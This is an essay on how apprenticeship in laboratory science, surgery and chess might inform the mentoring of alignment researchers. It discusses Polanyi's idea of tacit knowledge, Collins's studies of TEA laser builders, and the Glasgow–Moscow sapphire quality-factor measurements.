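# Apprenticeship in laboratory science, surgery and chess as precedents for mentoring alignment researchers

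## What is a research mentor trying to pass on?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot easily check the systems' work. The field is young and has no standard course of training, so many newcomers learn it from a mentor who has completed research projects and meets with them about once a week to discuss what to do next. Several programmes now arrange these pairings.

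Fields older than alignment research have long relied on apprenticeship, which means learning by doing real work beside someone who can already do it, with responsibility growing over time. Scientists learn techniques in laboratories where those techniques already work, surgeons spend years operating under supervision before they operate alone, and chess players study games that stronger players have commented on. Chess fits the definition loosely, since the stronger player may be present only through written comments. Whether any of these methods would help train alignment researchers depends on what a mentor has to pass on, and one ordinary decision is enough to illustrate most of that.

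Suppose a junior researcher wants to detect when a language model makes false statements. She trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output). She expected the probe to work only on the topics she trained it on. After three weeks, it works almost as well on topics that weren't in the training data.

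That could be a valuable result, because a probe that carries over to new topics might be useful where nobody has labelled the statements. It could also be an accident of her data. Maybe the false statements are slightly longer, or contain the word "not" more often, and the probe is responding to that. She has five weeks left. She can check the result, extend it to larger models, or drop it and go back to her original plan.

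She has to know what a probe is, what other people have found with probes, and that a classifier can score well by tracking a feature nobody intended. She can get most of these facts from papers. She also needs technique, such as how to extract activations, build a control set in which true and false statements have the same length, and notice that test data has leaked into the training data. Tutorials cover part of that, and she'll probably pick up the rest faster by watching someone debug.

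Even with all the facts and all the technique, she would still have to choose which test to run first and when to stop. The rule "always check a surprising result" doesn't settle either choice, because checking has no natural end. She could test for length, negation, overlapping topics, wrong labels or an unlucky random seed, and each test takes a day or two.

She could instead compare the time a decisive check would take, *c*, with the time she would expect to lose by skipping it. That expected loss is *p* × *W*, where *p* is the chance that the result is an artefact and *W* is the time she would lose by extending an artefact. Leaving aside the option of dropping the result, checking first saves time on average when *p* × *W* is greater than *c*. If she would lose four weeks and the check takes one, she should check if *p* is above a quarter. But she can't get *p* from her data. A mentor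 who has watched many such results hold up or collapse may have a decent sense of *p*, but may be unable to defend the estimate.

She lacks research judgment, the ability to choose well when no rule settles which problem to take up, which experiment to run, when to trust a result or when to stop. Alignment researchers more often call this research taste, especially when they mean the choice of problems and approaches. *Research Taste*, by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson on the AI Alignment Forum, defines it as the "intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". That describes the feel for *p* fairly well but leaves out the inequality, which is also part of judging well and is easy to write down. The definition also depends on someone eventually being able to tell which lines of inquiry were productive.

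Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), treats taste as something a person can cultivate, and devotes an instalment of his series *How I Think About My Research Process* to it. Another instalment, *My Research Process*, contains a warning that applies directly to the probe. Nanda writes that having too little scepticism just feels like doing research. If so, the junior researcher may skip a check without noticing and feel that the work is going well. This is one reason to have a second person look at the work, and it holds even if there is nothing mysterious about taste.

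### Polanyi's claim

The modern idea that a practitioner's most important knowledge may be hard to put into words comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born physical chemist who became a philosopher. He set it out at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and more briefly in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he summarized it by saying that we can know more than we can tell. Tacit knowledge now means knowledge that people can pass on through contact but have not put, or cannot put, fully into words, formulas or diagrams.

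Polanyi began from science, though his best-known examples are about bicycles and faces. He held in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea to start from, and that there are no firm rules for verifying or refuting a proposed solution. He added that some plausible rules do exist, but research often succeeds by contradicting them. Both points apply to the probe, where the researcher has to judge whether the surprise is worth pursuing and when to believe it.

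Polanyi uses the example of cycling to show how someone can know a thing without being able to state it. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards the side on which she is falling. For small angles, the radius of the curve she needs is proportional to *v*²/*α*, where *v* is her speed and *α* the angle of imbalance. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and a beginner who memorises it still falls off. Polanyi concluded that such a rule is useless to a person until she knows it tacitly.

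Polanyi distinguished focal awareness, which a person has of what she attends to, from subsidiary awareness, which she has of the things she relies on while attending to it. A pianist attends to the music and relies on her fingers. If she attends to her fingers instead, the playing may break down. Someone feeling his way in the dark with a stick at first notices jerks against his palm, but with practice he feels the objects at the far end of the stick. Polanyi called combining many half-noticed clues into one perceived thing "tacit knowing", and he thought that scientific discovery was the same process applied to a harder object over a longer time. On his account, a mentor who glances at a junior researcher's plot and says "that looks like a leak" is relying on a dozen features of the plot that the mentor may be unable to list.

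Polanyi also cited an experiment in which people reacted to a pattern they couldn't describe. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who published the work around 1950, briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they couldn't say which syllables these were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 and, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960. Choosing a research project is far more complex than anticipating a shock, and Polanyi himself said he would not have relied on the experiment so much without his other evidence.

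Yu's *Tradition, Authority and Originality in a Post-critical Perspective* quotes a passage from *Personal Knowledge* in which Polanyi says that an art nobody can specify in detail can be passed on only by example, from master to apprentice. Such an art therefore spreads only as far as personal contact, and it can die out within a generation. Polanyi's example was the violin. Two centuries after Stradivari, people with microscopes and chemistry still could not make what he had made routinely. A student who works near a good scientist also learns things that seldom appear in published papers. An earlier book by Polanyi, which Yu also quotes, describes them: how the master picks problems and techniques, reacts to new clues and unforeseen difficulties, talks about other people's work, and keeps speculating about possibilities that mostly come to nothing.

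In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi acknowledges that an apprentice can pick up rules of the art that the master does not explicitly know only by imitating the master and, to that extent, surrendering uncritically. But an apprentice who copies uncritically also copies mistakes. If the mentor habitually trusts probes too easily, the junior researcher will learn to do the same, and neither may notice. Polanyi's answer, as Yu presents it, was that scientific authority exists to put students in touch with reality for themselves, so that they gain independent grounds for opposing that authority. This is a good answer where mistakes become evident fairly soon, but a much weaker one where a student could follow a mistaken master for years without encountering anything that shows the mistake.

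### Knowledge nobody has written down, and knowledge perhaps nobody can

The definition of tacit knowledge covers two different situations. A mentor may know that false statements in a popular data set run longer than true ones, but never have written this down because it seemed too minor to publish and nobody asked. She could explain it in one sentence of an email. But she might write ten pages about her feel for *p* and leave the reader no better at estimating it.

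The difference matters to a mentor because apprenticeship is a slow, labor-intensive substitute for better documentation in the case of the data set, but may be the only thing that works in the case of the estimate. Much casual talk about tacit knowledge fails to distinguish them. Matuschak, in *Domains involving tacit knowledge often rely on apprenticeship*, notes that people can learn plenty of skills from books and explainer videos but find it hard to become good researchers or designers that way, and he suggests tacit knowledge as a key reason. The observation seems right, but it would also hold if the experts simply hadn't bothered to write down what they know.

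Polanyi (1962) argued in *Tacit Knowing* that every instruction leaves a gap, which the pupil has to close by an intelligent effort of his own. In closing it, the pupil discovers something the teacher was not able to tell him. Polanyi was answering the objection that people teach skills successfully, so they must be able to tell what they know. His answer is persuasive, but it establishes only that telling is never quite enough, not that the teacher has already told everything she could.

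Polanyi's own examples suggest that the boundary of what can be specified moves. Motion studies can identify some of the muscle movements in a skill, and he granted that this may help in training, although a learner who has mastered the fragments must still find the knack of combining them. In the experiments with shocks, people could easily observe the syllables once somebody pointed them out. He called the knowledge in another experiment, by Hefferline and colleagues, unspecifiable "in a stronger sense". People learned to shut off an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, and the experimenters could register it only by amplifying its electrical signal a million times. Even here, the experimenters did find out what the subjects were doing, although the subjects themselves couldn't.

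The organisation theorist Tsoukas (2002) objects to the idea of converting tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. In his view, skilled people can only display tacit knowledge in what they do, and new knowledge arises when social interaction draws their attention to their own performance in a new way. Polanyi can sound just as strict. He thought that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, so wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable. His argument about rules, which applies to vague ones like "check surprising results", supports a similar conclusion. As Yu reconstructs it, someone who applies a vague rule has to interpret it, and a further rule for interpreting the first would need interpreting too, so at some point the person just has to judge.

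Writing things down still helps, and Polanyi's account of learning to drive shows this better than his slogans do. A beginner memorizes the manual, matches the words to the pedals, and with practice can drive without thinking about the text. The manual isn't enough by itself, but it helps. So when a mentor says that her judgment can't be put into words, a sensible response is to have her try anyway, give the result to a stranger, and see how far the stranger gets. Whatever the stranger still can't do may require contact with the mentor. The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into finer classes, according to why it stays tacit.

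### Three fields and a test for analogies

Laboratory science, surgery and chess are useful precedents because each has a long-established way of passing on skill, and researchers have studied each from outside. Sociologists have followed scientists between laboratories, medical educators have assessed surgeons in training, and psychologists have tested chess players of very different strengths. The fields also differ in how people recognise success. In chess, the result of the game is a clear success criterion, meaning an agreed sign of success that doesn't depend on the mentor's opinion. A scientist building a laser can see whether it fires, but one measuring something for the first time may have no such sign. A surgeon can see whether the patient recovers, but often only some time after the operation, and recovery depends on more than the surgeon's decisions.

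Given those differences, people may learn two similar-looking kinds of work in different ways, so a field's general resemblance to alignment research is weak evidence that its mentoring practices would work there. A better test is to identify a practice and the condition that makes it work, then ask whether alignment research meets that condition.

A child learns to ride a bicycle by trying over and over while a parent runs alongside and holds on less and less. This practice works because the child can tell at once from a wobble or a fall that she has lost her balance, whatever the parent thinks, and because a fall is usually minor enough that she can try again.

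The decision about the probe meets that condition poorly. If the junior researcher drops a result that was real, quite possibly nobody will ever find out. If she extends an artefact, she may learn of it from a reviewer months later, or never. Letting her decide and learn from what happens would therefore teach her little about this kind of decision, though it would teach her a lot about debugging, where a mistake crashes the program within minutes. The same practice can work for one part of a project and fail for another. A mentor can sometimes supply a missing condition, for instance by planting a known flaw in a data set and seeing whether the newcomer finds it.

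## Why could no laboratory build the TEA laser from papers alone?

Harry Collins became interested in tacit knowledge through studying the TEA laser, which a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. In 1971, as a sociology student, he began asking physicists in British laboratories how they had learned to build one. Several people had tried to work from written descriptions, but when Collins reported his findings in *The TEA Set* (1974), he had not yet spoken to anyone who had succeeded that way.

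Polanyi argued mostly from examples like riding a bicycle, playing the piano and recognizing faces, whereas Collins studied working scientists who were trying to learn something difficult from one another. But his study was small, and he has sometimes made it sound tidier than it was.

### A discharge that wouldn't spread

TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". Most gas lasers get their energy from an electric current through the gas. The current "pumps" the molecules, meaning it raises them to a state in which they can amplify light. A denser gas has more molecules to pump, so in the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power by raising the pressure.

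Current in a dense gas tends to collapse into an arc, a thin bright channel that leaves most of the gas unpumped. According to Collins, this usually happens above a few torr, while atmospheric pressure is 760 torr. In early 1970, nobody outside the Canadian laboratory had run a gas laser above about half an atmosphere.

The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to build up. They also sent the current across the laser instead of along its length, which kept the voltage manageable. A note accompanying Gibson, Kimmitt and colleagues (1975), *A wide bandwidth detection and display system*, gives the voltage as tens of kilovolts across a centimetre or so of carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. The required voltage rises roughly in proportion to the gap, so sending the current along a metre of the same gas would have taken millions of volts. The laser produced infrared pulses of megawatt power,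 each lasting a few hundred nanoseconds.

In the first version, a row of pins faced a metal bar. A later version, the double discharge laser, used a small preliminary discharge to prepare the gas for the main pulse. Its inventors found it more or less by accident. They had replaced the pins with fins, suspected the electric field was now too even, and added some wires to disturb it. The discharge improved, though not for the reason they had expected. One scientist told Collins he had four contradictory theories of how these lasers worked.

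The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and much of it was standard in any laser laboratory. Someone who had already built a pin laser could build another in a few days, so neither money nor scale was what kept laboratories from building one from papers alone.

### Finding the builders

*Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), an interview, describes how the study began as Collins's master's dissertation. He planned to trace how information travelled between scientists, but he had been reading the philosophers Peter Winch and Ludwig Wittgenstein and already suspected that learning to build a laser was more like learning a language than like receiving facts. The phrase "tacit knowledge" came later, when a journal referee told him that he was writing about Polanyi's subject. So Collins didn't set out to confirm Polanyi, but his results did support an idea he had from the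 start.

He found the laboratories by snowball sampling, asking each builder for the names of others. By the summer of 1971 he had identified five university departments and two government laboratories in Britain that had built a TEA laser or were building one. Nobody could yet buy one. He interviewed members of each laboratory at length and looked at their equipment. Later he interviewed people at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

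Snowball sampling would easily miss a group that had built the laser from journal articles without talking to anyone, because nobody would know to name it. So Collins looked for such groups in three other ways, but found only laboratories he already knew about. He found three through a questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country, four in applications to the main research funder, and one by searching for papers that cited the original work.

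That is only partly reassuring, because each check on its own missed many of the laboratories known to exist. If the three checks were independent, and an isolated laboratory were as easy to find as the other seven, the probability that all three would miss it is 4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7, or about one in five. An isolated laboratory may have been harder to find than the others, which would make that probability higher. Collins probably didn't miss an isolated laboratory that succeeded, but the possibility isn't remote.

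Collins had a much clearer test of success. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he recalls that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. He and the physicists could therefore agree on who had acquired the skill, even when they couldn't say what the skill was. He lost that advantage when he moved on to studying gravitational-wave detectors, because the physicists disagreed about whether any detector worked.

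### What the successful builders had in common

Every laboratory in the study except the Canadian originator learned to build a working laser through contact with a laboratory that already had one. Some sent visitors and followed up by telephone. In four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, a person moved for a longer period, as a visiting fellow, a student on placement or a temporary worker. Those who tried to rely on written sources failed. Collins counted preprints and internal reports as written sources, along with journal articles.

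Every laboratory that passed on the technique had built a working TEA laser itself. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. He concluded that an intermediary couldn't just pass the knowledge along, because part of it was the intermediary's own skill.

Two failures are too few to be strong evidence that mentors should be practitioners. Learners who went to builders often failed at first too. If intermediaries taught as well as builders, and half of all attempts failed even with a good teacher, two failures in a row would still happen a quarter of the time. All the source laboratories had working lasers, but this adds little evidence, since a physicist who wants a working laser will naturally look for someone who has one.

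Contact with an expert did not guarantee success either. Collins writes that attempts to build the laser after a visit often failed, and that the learners then had to visit or telephone again. One British group, which entered the field too late to be in his sample, built what seemed to be an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. The copy didn't work, and the group gave up after failing to find out why.

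In the 2018 interview, Collins remembers a "very clean result", in which people with working lasers had spent time with others who had them, and people whose lasers didn't work had not. The 1974 paper supports the first claim much better than the second. His book *Changing Order* (1985) is closer to the paper. In a passage quoted in course notes titled *Collins*, he writes that learners were unlikely to succeed without extended contact, and that some failed even when information seemed to flow freely. He adds that scientists couldn't tell whether they had the necessary skill until they tried to build the laser.

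### A long lead and a banister rail

Two details show how a physicist could follow a good description and still end up with a dead laser.

The laser draws its pulse from a large, heavy capacitor, which stores charge and releases it quickly. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect, but not how far apart they should be. As Collins explained to Physics Today, someone working from the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench and run a lead to the top electrode. Someone who had seen a working laser would instead build a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because that was how the working one looked.

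The frame matters because every lead has inductance, which is a resistance to changes in current, and a longer lead has more. With a given capacitor, the time the current takes to build up grows roughly with the square root of the inductance, so a circuit with nine times the inductance takes about three times as long. The design depends on finishing the pulse before an arc can form, so a slow circuit can make a laser fail even if its wiring is correct on paper.

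The second detail is the shape of the double discharge laser's electrodes. They were supposed to follow a Rogowski profile, a curve that keeps the electric field even towards the edges, where sparks tend to start. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the machining impossible. Another had shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

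The diagram left out something that mattered, and the precision specified for the equations was unnecessary. A learner with only the documents couldn't tell which features of the laser he had to copy exactly.

The experts often didn't know which details mattered either. A member of the originating laboratory told Collins about a laser elsewhere that worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. Collins's source had noticed this only because of his previous experience. A less experienced visitor could have inspected the same laser, with a host who hid nothing, and missed the importance of the inductance.

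### How much of this was secrecy?

Perhaps the papers were deliberately inadequate. Collins himself found plenty of evidence for this. He writes that the early articles were little more than claims to priority, and some physicists told him that the articles would have misled a builder more than they helped. A member of the originating laboratory said openly that a published article contains enough to prove that its authors succeeded, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

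Visitors could also fail to get the information they needed. Nobody reported being refused a visit, and nearly every laboratory described itself as open to anyone. But hosts sometimes showed only part of the apparatus, or answered every question truthfully and volunteered nothing. The second tactic works well against a novice, who doesn't know what to ask.

The British universities were competing, or felt they were. One had lost a grant because its proposal resembled another university's project. Among the six laboratories other than the leading one, eight of the fifteen possible pairs didn't know of each other's work on the laser. When Collins told them who the others were, they arranged no new contacts, so ignorance explains little of their lack of contact. The leading British laboratory, a government defence establishment that Collins calls Grimbledon, helped nearly everyone. It was far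 enough ahead to have little to fear from the universities, and it became less accessible only when the enquiries became a burden.

Eleven of the twelve transfers grew out of an earlier exchange or acquaintance. In one case, a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory. The twelfth transfer began with only a letter, and the link seemed fragile until the learners placed students at the source laboratory.

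Two explanations fit this pattern. Personal contact may pass on things that nobody can write down, or it may persuade people to share things they would rather not print. The counts can't separate the two, because a long friendly visit does both. Collins (2001) later drew the distinction himself in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, a study of a difficult measurement on crystals. He calls tricks of the trade that people hide, or that journals have no room for, "concealed knowledge", and treats it as the least interesting kind. He separates it from cases in which the expert doesn't realise that the learner needs to hear something, or doesn't know that it matters.

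The electrodes look like one of the latter cases. A laboratory protecting a secret could have exaggerated the precision required, but Collins blames poor understanding of the device, and the scientists' contradictory theories make that easy to believe. Two of the North American laboratories sold patent rights to firms that wanted to manufacture the laser, so they had good reason to help those firms succeed. The laboratories gave them both engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy. Firms often buy consultancy along with a patent, so this is only weak evidence that the drawings weren't enough.

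A second laser by the same person is a useful comparison because builders can't keep secrets from themselves. *Building a TEA Laser* (Collins and Harrison, 1975), a follow-up, is about an experienced builder making another one. Such a builder already has whatever knowledge the papers omit, whether or not he can state it. The 1974 paper's estimate that a practised builder could put together a pin laser in days suggests that people carried over a great deal from their first success, but it doesn't show how much of that they could have written down.

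Secrecy and competition probably explain much of why the early papers were so little use. They explain much less well why people failed after open visits, or why experts gave advice that made the job harder than it needed to be.

### Would a fuller manual have closed the gap?

Each of the two details above can be stated in a sentence. Some lasers that failed would have worked if their builders had been told to mount the capacitor right beside the top electrode, and one laboratory would have saved half a year if it had been told that the exact curve of the electrodes hardly matters. In this respect, both details are more like the quirk of the data set in the first section than the knack of riding a bicycle.

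An author can knowingly warn readers about a detail only if she knows it matters. A new experiment has an indefinite number of features that could matter, and a manual that described them all would bury the few important ones. Someone who writes up a working laser has usually never tried it with a long lead, so she has no reason to mention that hers is short. She may have copied the frame from somebody else's laser without thinking about it.

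"Tacit knowledge" may not be the right name for this. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012), a philosophical critique, objects that Collins's later definition of the tacit blurs the difference between a process in the world and somebody's knowledge of it. The lead's inductance, for example, affected the laser whether or not anyone knew about it. A builder who holds the capacitor up in a frame because the last laser had one has a habit that happens to work, but it seems a stretch to say that he knows something about inductance. On this reading, some of the laboratories passed lucky habits to one another. That would still be a reason to visit, though a visitor could pick up useless habits just as easily.

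The chemist Labinger (1995), in *Science as Culture*, makes a related complaint about Collins's book, which describes his hands-on attempt, with a scientist, to reproduce a new type of laser. Labinger thinks Collins puts too much emphasis on copying as a demonstration of competence. For a scientist, he argues, a major purpose of repeating an experiment is to find out which of its features are essential, since no two versions are identical. Whoever first tried a banister rail had learned something about the laser that the source laboratory apparently didn't know, and with enough such discoveries somebody can write a better manual.

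While Collins was writing, an American university laboratory was already trying to build a double discharge laser from a published article. The article had just appeared in a journal of scientific instruments and was unusually thorough, with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. Before doing anything else with the article, the laboratory telephoned the people who wrote it to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, it switched from aluminium electrodes to graphite ones and hired someone else to machine them. Collins didn't yet know whether the laser would work. Even if it did, the laboratory would have relied on a phone call as well as the article, though a phone call takes much less time and effort than a placement.

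In 2021 Collins told Physics Today that the journals had contained "very good information" about how to build the laser. If so, the failures would be stronger evidence for tacit knowledge, because the builders would have failed despite good instructions. But his 1974 account is much more critical of the early articles, and he wrote it while he was still talking to the people who had tried to use them. In 2021 he may have been thinking of the better articles that came later. Either way, the study found that physicists couldn't build the laser from the papers that existed, some of which deliberately left out details. It didn't test whether they could have built it from the best manual an expert could write.

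A laboratory could also build the laser without a manual or a visit. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a double discharge laser, and Collins accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the device without reading about it. Personal contact was the usual route in his network, and probably the quickest, but a team with enough skill and patience could replace it with trial and error. This was possible because each wrong guess resulted in a laser that didn't fire.

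The need for contact tends to shrink as a technique matures. Collins (2001) describes how scientists come to understand what they had been doing without noticing, and how someone eventually packages the experiment so that the user needs little skill. The TEA laser was packaged quickly. By 1974 two or three firms were selling versions, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own. Maggs (1976) tried to bring together everything then known about the design in *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system*, so that people could use the laser for practical work. If the pattern is general, researchers most need a mentor while a technique is new, which is also when the mentor understands it least.

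### A known device

Collins warned that his case was probably "untypically suitable" for his argument. The field was so new that the physicists hadn't absorbed the relevant skills during their training, when neither they nor a sociologist would have noticed. The skills also left visible traces in the apparatus. A study of an established or theoretical field might have found nothing, and Collins would say that tacit knowledge is hard to see there. He may be right, but his study of seven laboratories and one device can't show that. He offered it as an illustration of a philosophical argument about all of science, and it is too small to support that argument by itself.

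A more important limit, for anyone interested in research judgment, is that the British physicists all knew what they wanted to build. They also knew it could be built, because most of them had read so in a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. Knowing this helps a lot when a laser isn't working. A physicist who had built helium-neon lasers, an older type, told Collins that they took so much patience to start that nobody would believe they could work without already knowing it.

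Scientists learned skills from the visits equivalent to extracting activations and spotting leaked data in the probe example from the first section. They did not need to learn how to judge whether a surprising result deserved another two weeks. The evidence on how scientists learn to choose problems comes from elsewhere.

The Canadians had been in a position much more like the junior researcher's. People told them, in conversation and in writing, that the principle could not possibly work, and they carried on by trial and error. Once they had a working laser, a journal rejected their article because the referee didn't find it particularly interesting. None of the twelve transfers that Collins traced helps explain how the Canadians had known to keep going.

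## What passes during a laboratory visit, and what if nobody can tell which result is right?

By 1998, physicists at the University of Glasgow had failed several times to repeat a measurement that only one group, at Moscow State University, had ever made. They had to decide whether to keep trying, without being sure the measurement was possible. Collins interviewed them in the summer of 1999 and watched them work. His account of what they learned from the Russians is more detailed than his account of the TEA laser. It also covers how they came to believe that the result was real, which the laser study hardly discussed.

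### A crystal that rang for too long

The Moscow group had measured how slowly a small cylinder of sapphire stops vibrating. Physicists express this as the quality factor, or Q. An object with a high Q rings for a long time after someone strikes it, because it loses only a small fraction of its energy, 2π/*Q*, in each vibration. If it vibrates *f* times a second, its amplitude falls by half in about 0.22 × *Q*/*f* seconds. These crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. With a Q of 4×10⁸, the highest value Moscow reported, such a crystal would take about 37 minutes to fall to half its amplitude. With a Q of 5×10⁷, it would take less than five. (Collins mentions ringdown times of tens of years, which can't be right for crystals at this frequency.)

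The Russians, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had been reporting very high Q values for about twenty years. Their results interested physicists who were planning new detectors for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. The detectors reflect laser light off heavy mirrors. A mirror with a high Q confines most of its own vibration to narrow bands of frequencies, where it is less likely to mask a signal. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the Russian measurements, but before 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 5×10⁷.

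To measure Q, an experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it and pumps the air out of the chamber. An electric field sets the crystal vibrating. The experimenter then switches off the field and uses a laser to track the vibration as it decays.

Energy also leaks into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and the losses add up, so 1/*Q*(measured) = 1/*Q*(crystal) + 1/*Q*(everything else). Suppose the crystal has a Q of 4×10⁸, but the losses in the suspension alone would limit it to 5×10⁷. The experimenter will measure about 4.4×10⁷, a ninth of the true value, and can't tell from the number alone that the thread lowered it.

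Mistakes in this experiment therefore tend to make the reading too low. Collins points out that a crystal is very unlikely to pick up energy at its natural frequency by accident, so a falsely high reading is hard to get except by cheating. This counted in the Russians' favor, but Western physicists had other reasons for doubt. The Russian crystals might have been special, since the early Russian work on sapphire was for guiding cruise missiles, and the Moscow group did nothing to clear this up. Few people in the West knew how to rank Russian laboratories. Braginsky had a prominent supporter in Kip Thorne, a theorist at Caltech, but the American experimentalist Robert Dicke had publicly disputed one of the Moscow group's earlier results.

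### Two visits that seemed to fail

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Nobody measured a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left behind a piece of Russian sapphire that was supposed to have a Q of more than 10⁸. The Glasgow group tried twenty different suspensions over three weeks and never measured a Q above about 2×10⁷. When they emailed Checkhov, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece wasn't as good as he had said.

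Collins remarks that people would have taken this sequence almost as disproof if the claim had been about something paranormal. By January 1999, the Glasgow physicists had still not seen a high Q in Moscow or at home, but they believed the Russians and carried on.

Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire and spent 90 hours in the laboratory in one week. In mid-June, the group measured a Q above 10⁸, the first such measurement in the West, and then got a similar value from a crystal grown in America. A member of the Glasgow group who had worked with Checkhov later repeated the measurement at Stanford on another American-grown crystal, with no Russian present.

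The American crystals ruled out the idea that only Russian sapphire could ring for so long. The Stanford measurement is the best evidence that the skill had passed to the Glasgow group, because one of its members could now use it without the teacher. Still, this is a single case, and Collins reports no Western value as high as Moscow's 4×10⁸.

### Five kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins sorts the knowledge that can pass during a visit into five kinds, according to why the expert hasn't told the learner. He puts most of his examples in more than one kind.

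Concealed knowledge, meaning tricks that scientists withhold or leave out of their papers, may include how far to pump down the chamber. The Glasgow group had been pumping for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov pumped for about half as long and accepted a vacuum ten to a hundred times worse, because he could learn most of what he needed at the higher pressure and save the best vacuum for a final measurement. Physicists don't usually publish the pressure of an exploratory run. Yet getting a high Q took many runs, so knowing how to do each one faster was valuable.

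In cases of mismatched salience, the expert and the learner pay attention to different features, so the expert doesn't know what to mention and the learner doesn't know what to ask. Thread length is a good example. The Glasgow group had hung their crystals on threads about as long as those planned for a full-size detector, while Checkhov used the shortest he could. A thread has its own natural frequencies, and if one of them is close to the crystal's, the thread drains the crystal's energy. Halving the thread's length doubles the spacing between its frequencies, which makes a match less likely. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues includes a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but readers could easily assume that it wasn't to scale.

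An expert can convey ostensive knowledge only by pointing, demonstrating or letting the learner feel something. The clamp, for instance, has to grip the thread sharply where it enters, but not sharply enough to cut it. The Russians had described the clamping and said it was important, but no ordinary unit exists for the amount of care a job needs. The Glasgow physicists found out how important the clamping was only when they watched Checkhov make one tiny adjustment after another.

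Unrecognized knowledge is a habit the expert doesn't realize matters, and the learner can copy it without either of them noticing. Collins puts the thread and its grease partly in this category. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire and a laboratory grease called Apiezon. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk, which he greased with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied the ear method and found that some people's skin was too dry for it. Their notebook later included entries about switching from "George-grease" back to "Fred-grease".

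The amount of grease was harder to copy. With too much, the crystal wobbles, and with too little, the thread sticks and slips. During a run that Collins watched, the Q came out slightly lower than expected, and one of the physicists explained that the band of grease on the crystal had looked a little thin. He may well have been able to see this, but he said so after the reading, when a disappointing number would have made it easy to find fault with the grease.

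The fifth kind, uncognized or uncognizable knowledge, covers things people do without knowing how, such as speaking their native language grammatically. Collins found no example of it passing between Moscow and Glasgow. He thinks the two groups already shared the broad language of science, and that differences in this kind of knowledge show up only between people with very different scientific outlooks. He may be right, but a feel for which problems are worth taking up probably belongs to this kind if people can't explain it. The sapphire case contains no evidence about how that feel passes from one person to another.

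Materials as well as knowledge passed between the groups. Checkhov supplied the silk thread himself, and the Russians had found by trial and error that other silks gave lower Qs. Sending the Glasgow group the right thread might have prevented some of their failures, even without a visitor.

### Trust and patience

According to Collins, the Glasgow physicists came to believe the Russian results after a few days in Moscow, months before they measured a high Q themselves. The Russians' care impressed them. The Glasgow group's leader, whom Collins calls Donald, also described working beside Checkhov in Glasgow. Checkhov would predict that a change would make the reading worse, and when they made the change, it did.

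The group could test these small predictions at once, so its trust wasn't blind. But Donald was speaking after the success of June 1999, and he may have remembered more certainty than he had felt in January. The group's persistence is better evidence than his account, because people rarely work through months of failure for a result they think is imaginary. Their trust came before the successful repetition and made it possible, whereas scientists usually expect a successful repetition to create trust.

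Donald said that the main thing they had learned was patience. In the past, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they had been tempted to take it as the true value. Checkhov would spend days changing one small thing after another before he believed such a number, because he knew that a reading can be steady when the same leak is there every time.

This was a lesson about when to stop, so it was closer to research judgment than anything the laser builders are known to have learned from their visits. It also depended on an unusual feature of the experiment, which was that nearly every mistake pushed the number down. That made it sensible to keep adjusting until the number went up. In an experiment where mistakes can also push the number up, someone who does this will eventually get whatever result she hopes for.

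Collins proposes that papers could convey some of this patience without a visit by including a second-order measure of skill, a report of how hard the procedure was to carry out the first time and how hard it remains. In an invented example, a group writes that it needed 17 months and about 165 runs to get its first result and now needs about 7 runs for each new sample.

His invented figures show how useful such a report could be. Suppose a laboratory has failed twenty times in a row. If its physicists assume that one run in seven succeeds, they would expect a streak that bad only about 5% of the time, and they may reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the original claim. If they know that a first success took 165 runs, and so put the chance at about 1 in 165 per run, they would expect twenty straight failures 89% of the time, so the failures would be almost no evidence against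 the claim. Real runs aren't independent, because people learn from them, but even a rough figure would help. Collins admits that, under the current conventions of scientific writing, reporting such difficulties would look like weakness.

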